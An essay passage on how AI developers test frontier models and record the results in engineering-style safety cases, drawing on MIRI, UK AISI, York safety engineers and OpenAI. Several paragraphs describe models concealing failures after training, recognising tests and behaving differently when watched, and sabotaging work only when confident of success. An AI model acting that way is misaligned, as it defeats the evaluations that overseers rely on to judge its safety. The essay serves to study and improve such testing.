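Training can make this worse. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, as its author did in former work at ExxonMobil. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare stays hidden until someone needs it. The essay argues that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive better, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

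Training a model against the failures that red-teamers find can make it better at concealing other failures, whereas rejecting cracked bearings does not make cracks in the next batch harder to detect. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training, as OpenAI did with half of its jailbreak prompts for Astra. These held-out tests are a good check on whether a model has merely learned particular tests, but the model may still recognise a new test as a test.

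#### Better tests

One remedy is to make tests that models can't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI found no sabotage by three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, which is much better evidence than finding none in a test that models can easily recognise. But UK AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, so it could behave well in a realistic test because the opportunity was poor.

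Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. However, they knew what difference they had trained into the model, and a developer looking for an unknown one would lack that knowledge.

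The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. This was reasonable, because a clean score would have looked like evidence of good behaviour and the evaluator had no way to tell whether it was.

The problem is probably smaller for misuse. A red-teamer's jailbreak can be word for word the same as a criminal's, so a model has less evidence for telling a test from real use. The manager's claim therefore looks stronger for jailbreaks than for an agent's own misconduct.

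### Recording the claim in a safety case

A safety case attaches evidence to each claim, so a reader can see which step of the argument to doubt. The UK nuclear industry first formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Many engineers draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 estimate that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

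For the cybersecurity exercise, part of the case might look like this, with illustrative evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The team examined every listed part and command | Worksheet and control structure; a second analyst redid 10% of the entries | The other 90% had one reader |
| The description leaves out nothing serious | Review by an engineer from the firm that set up the network | Nobody has inspected the server that runs the tool interface |
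| Each severe hazard had an adequate test | 400 runs for each, in four settings | A behaviour in 0.4% of runs could easily be missing from one setting |
| Exploration would find a serious unlisted failure | Explorers found 9 of 20 planted faults | All 20 were faults in the network or software |
| The agent behaves in tests as in use | The agent mentioned a test in 3% of transcripts | It may recognise tests without mentioning them |

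The column listing gaps may be the most useful. The team didn't know that the tool interface was connected to the internet, but it could know that nobody had inspected the server. Once the team records this gap, a reviewer can ask for an inspection, which would reveal the connection.

The planted faults give a detection rate of 45%, so a 30% starting chance that an unlisted serious failure mode exists would fall to about 19%. This holds only if real failures are no harder to find than the planted ones and the agent hides nothing in tests. As its main claim, the team could honestly say that it found no serious failure modes beyond its 40 listed hazards, using the stated methods by the stated date, and that it puts the chance of a remaining one at 19% or more. The team could not conclude from these results that few serious failure modes remain.

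The case also needs a hazard log, which tracks each hazard and what people have done about it, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. Adding a new model or tool to the exercise should therefore reopen the case.

### Critics of safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at York, think that most research on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name without enough of the practice. They mainly object that these cases typically begin when a model is ready for release and argue that it is safe because the developer can't find anything wrong with it. They write that aerospace systems are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not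 crash".

This applies to the manager's clean result, which is evidence from the end of the process. Feakins and colleagues would also want to know what the developer did earlier, such as removing information about weapons from the training data. They accept that safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company already wanted to do.

AI researchers can fairly reply that an engine's designers can predict much of its behaviour from the design, whereas developers discover much of a model's behaviour by testing it. The safety argument for AI therefore has to rely more on testing, even if the developer did everything right beforehand. Good training decisions still help, because they can make a failure mode less likely before any test begins.

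The example safety case by Feakins and colleagues has the same difficulty with unlisted hazards. It includes an entry for confidence that the list of hazardous behaviours is complete, but the evidence in the diagram concerns two named hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment. The diagram is only meant as an illustration, but it shows how easily people can gather evidence mainly for the hazards they have named.

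The MIRI essay calls for something simpler, which is for AI labs to do what engineers in mature industries do and tell decision-makers how large a risk is before any safeguards, what the safeguards are, and how much risk remains. Its author knew of no major AI lab that had published a concrete estimate of the remaining risk from its work. NASA, by comparison, accepts a risk of up to 1 in 270 that a single mission will kill the crew.

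The author thinks superintelligent AI would very probably cause human extinction and favours an international agreement not to build it. Readers who reject both views could still want the estimate. Any estimate would rest on weak inputs, as the 19% does, but publishing it would let critics dispute the starting chance or the detection rate instead of arguing over whether a campaign was "extensive".

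OpenAI has moved some way towards these critics. In September, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it was still working towards. Its first guidelines applied to training and covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes for research models to protection against misuse after release. A safety case that drew on all these stages would go beyond the release-day argument that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

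A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes how the company brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on site and rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with that much access could plant faults without telling the red team and publish what share it found. Readers could then use that detection rate to interpret the next campaign that finds nothing new.
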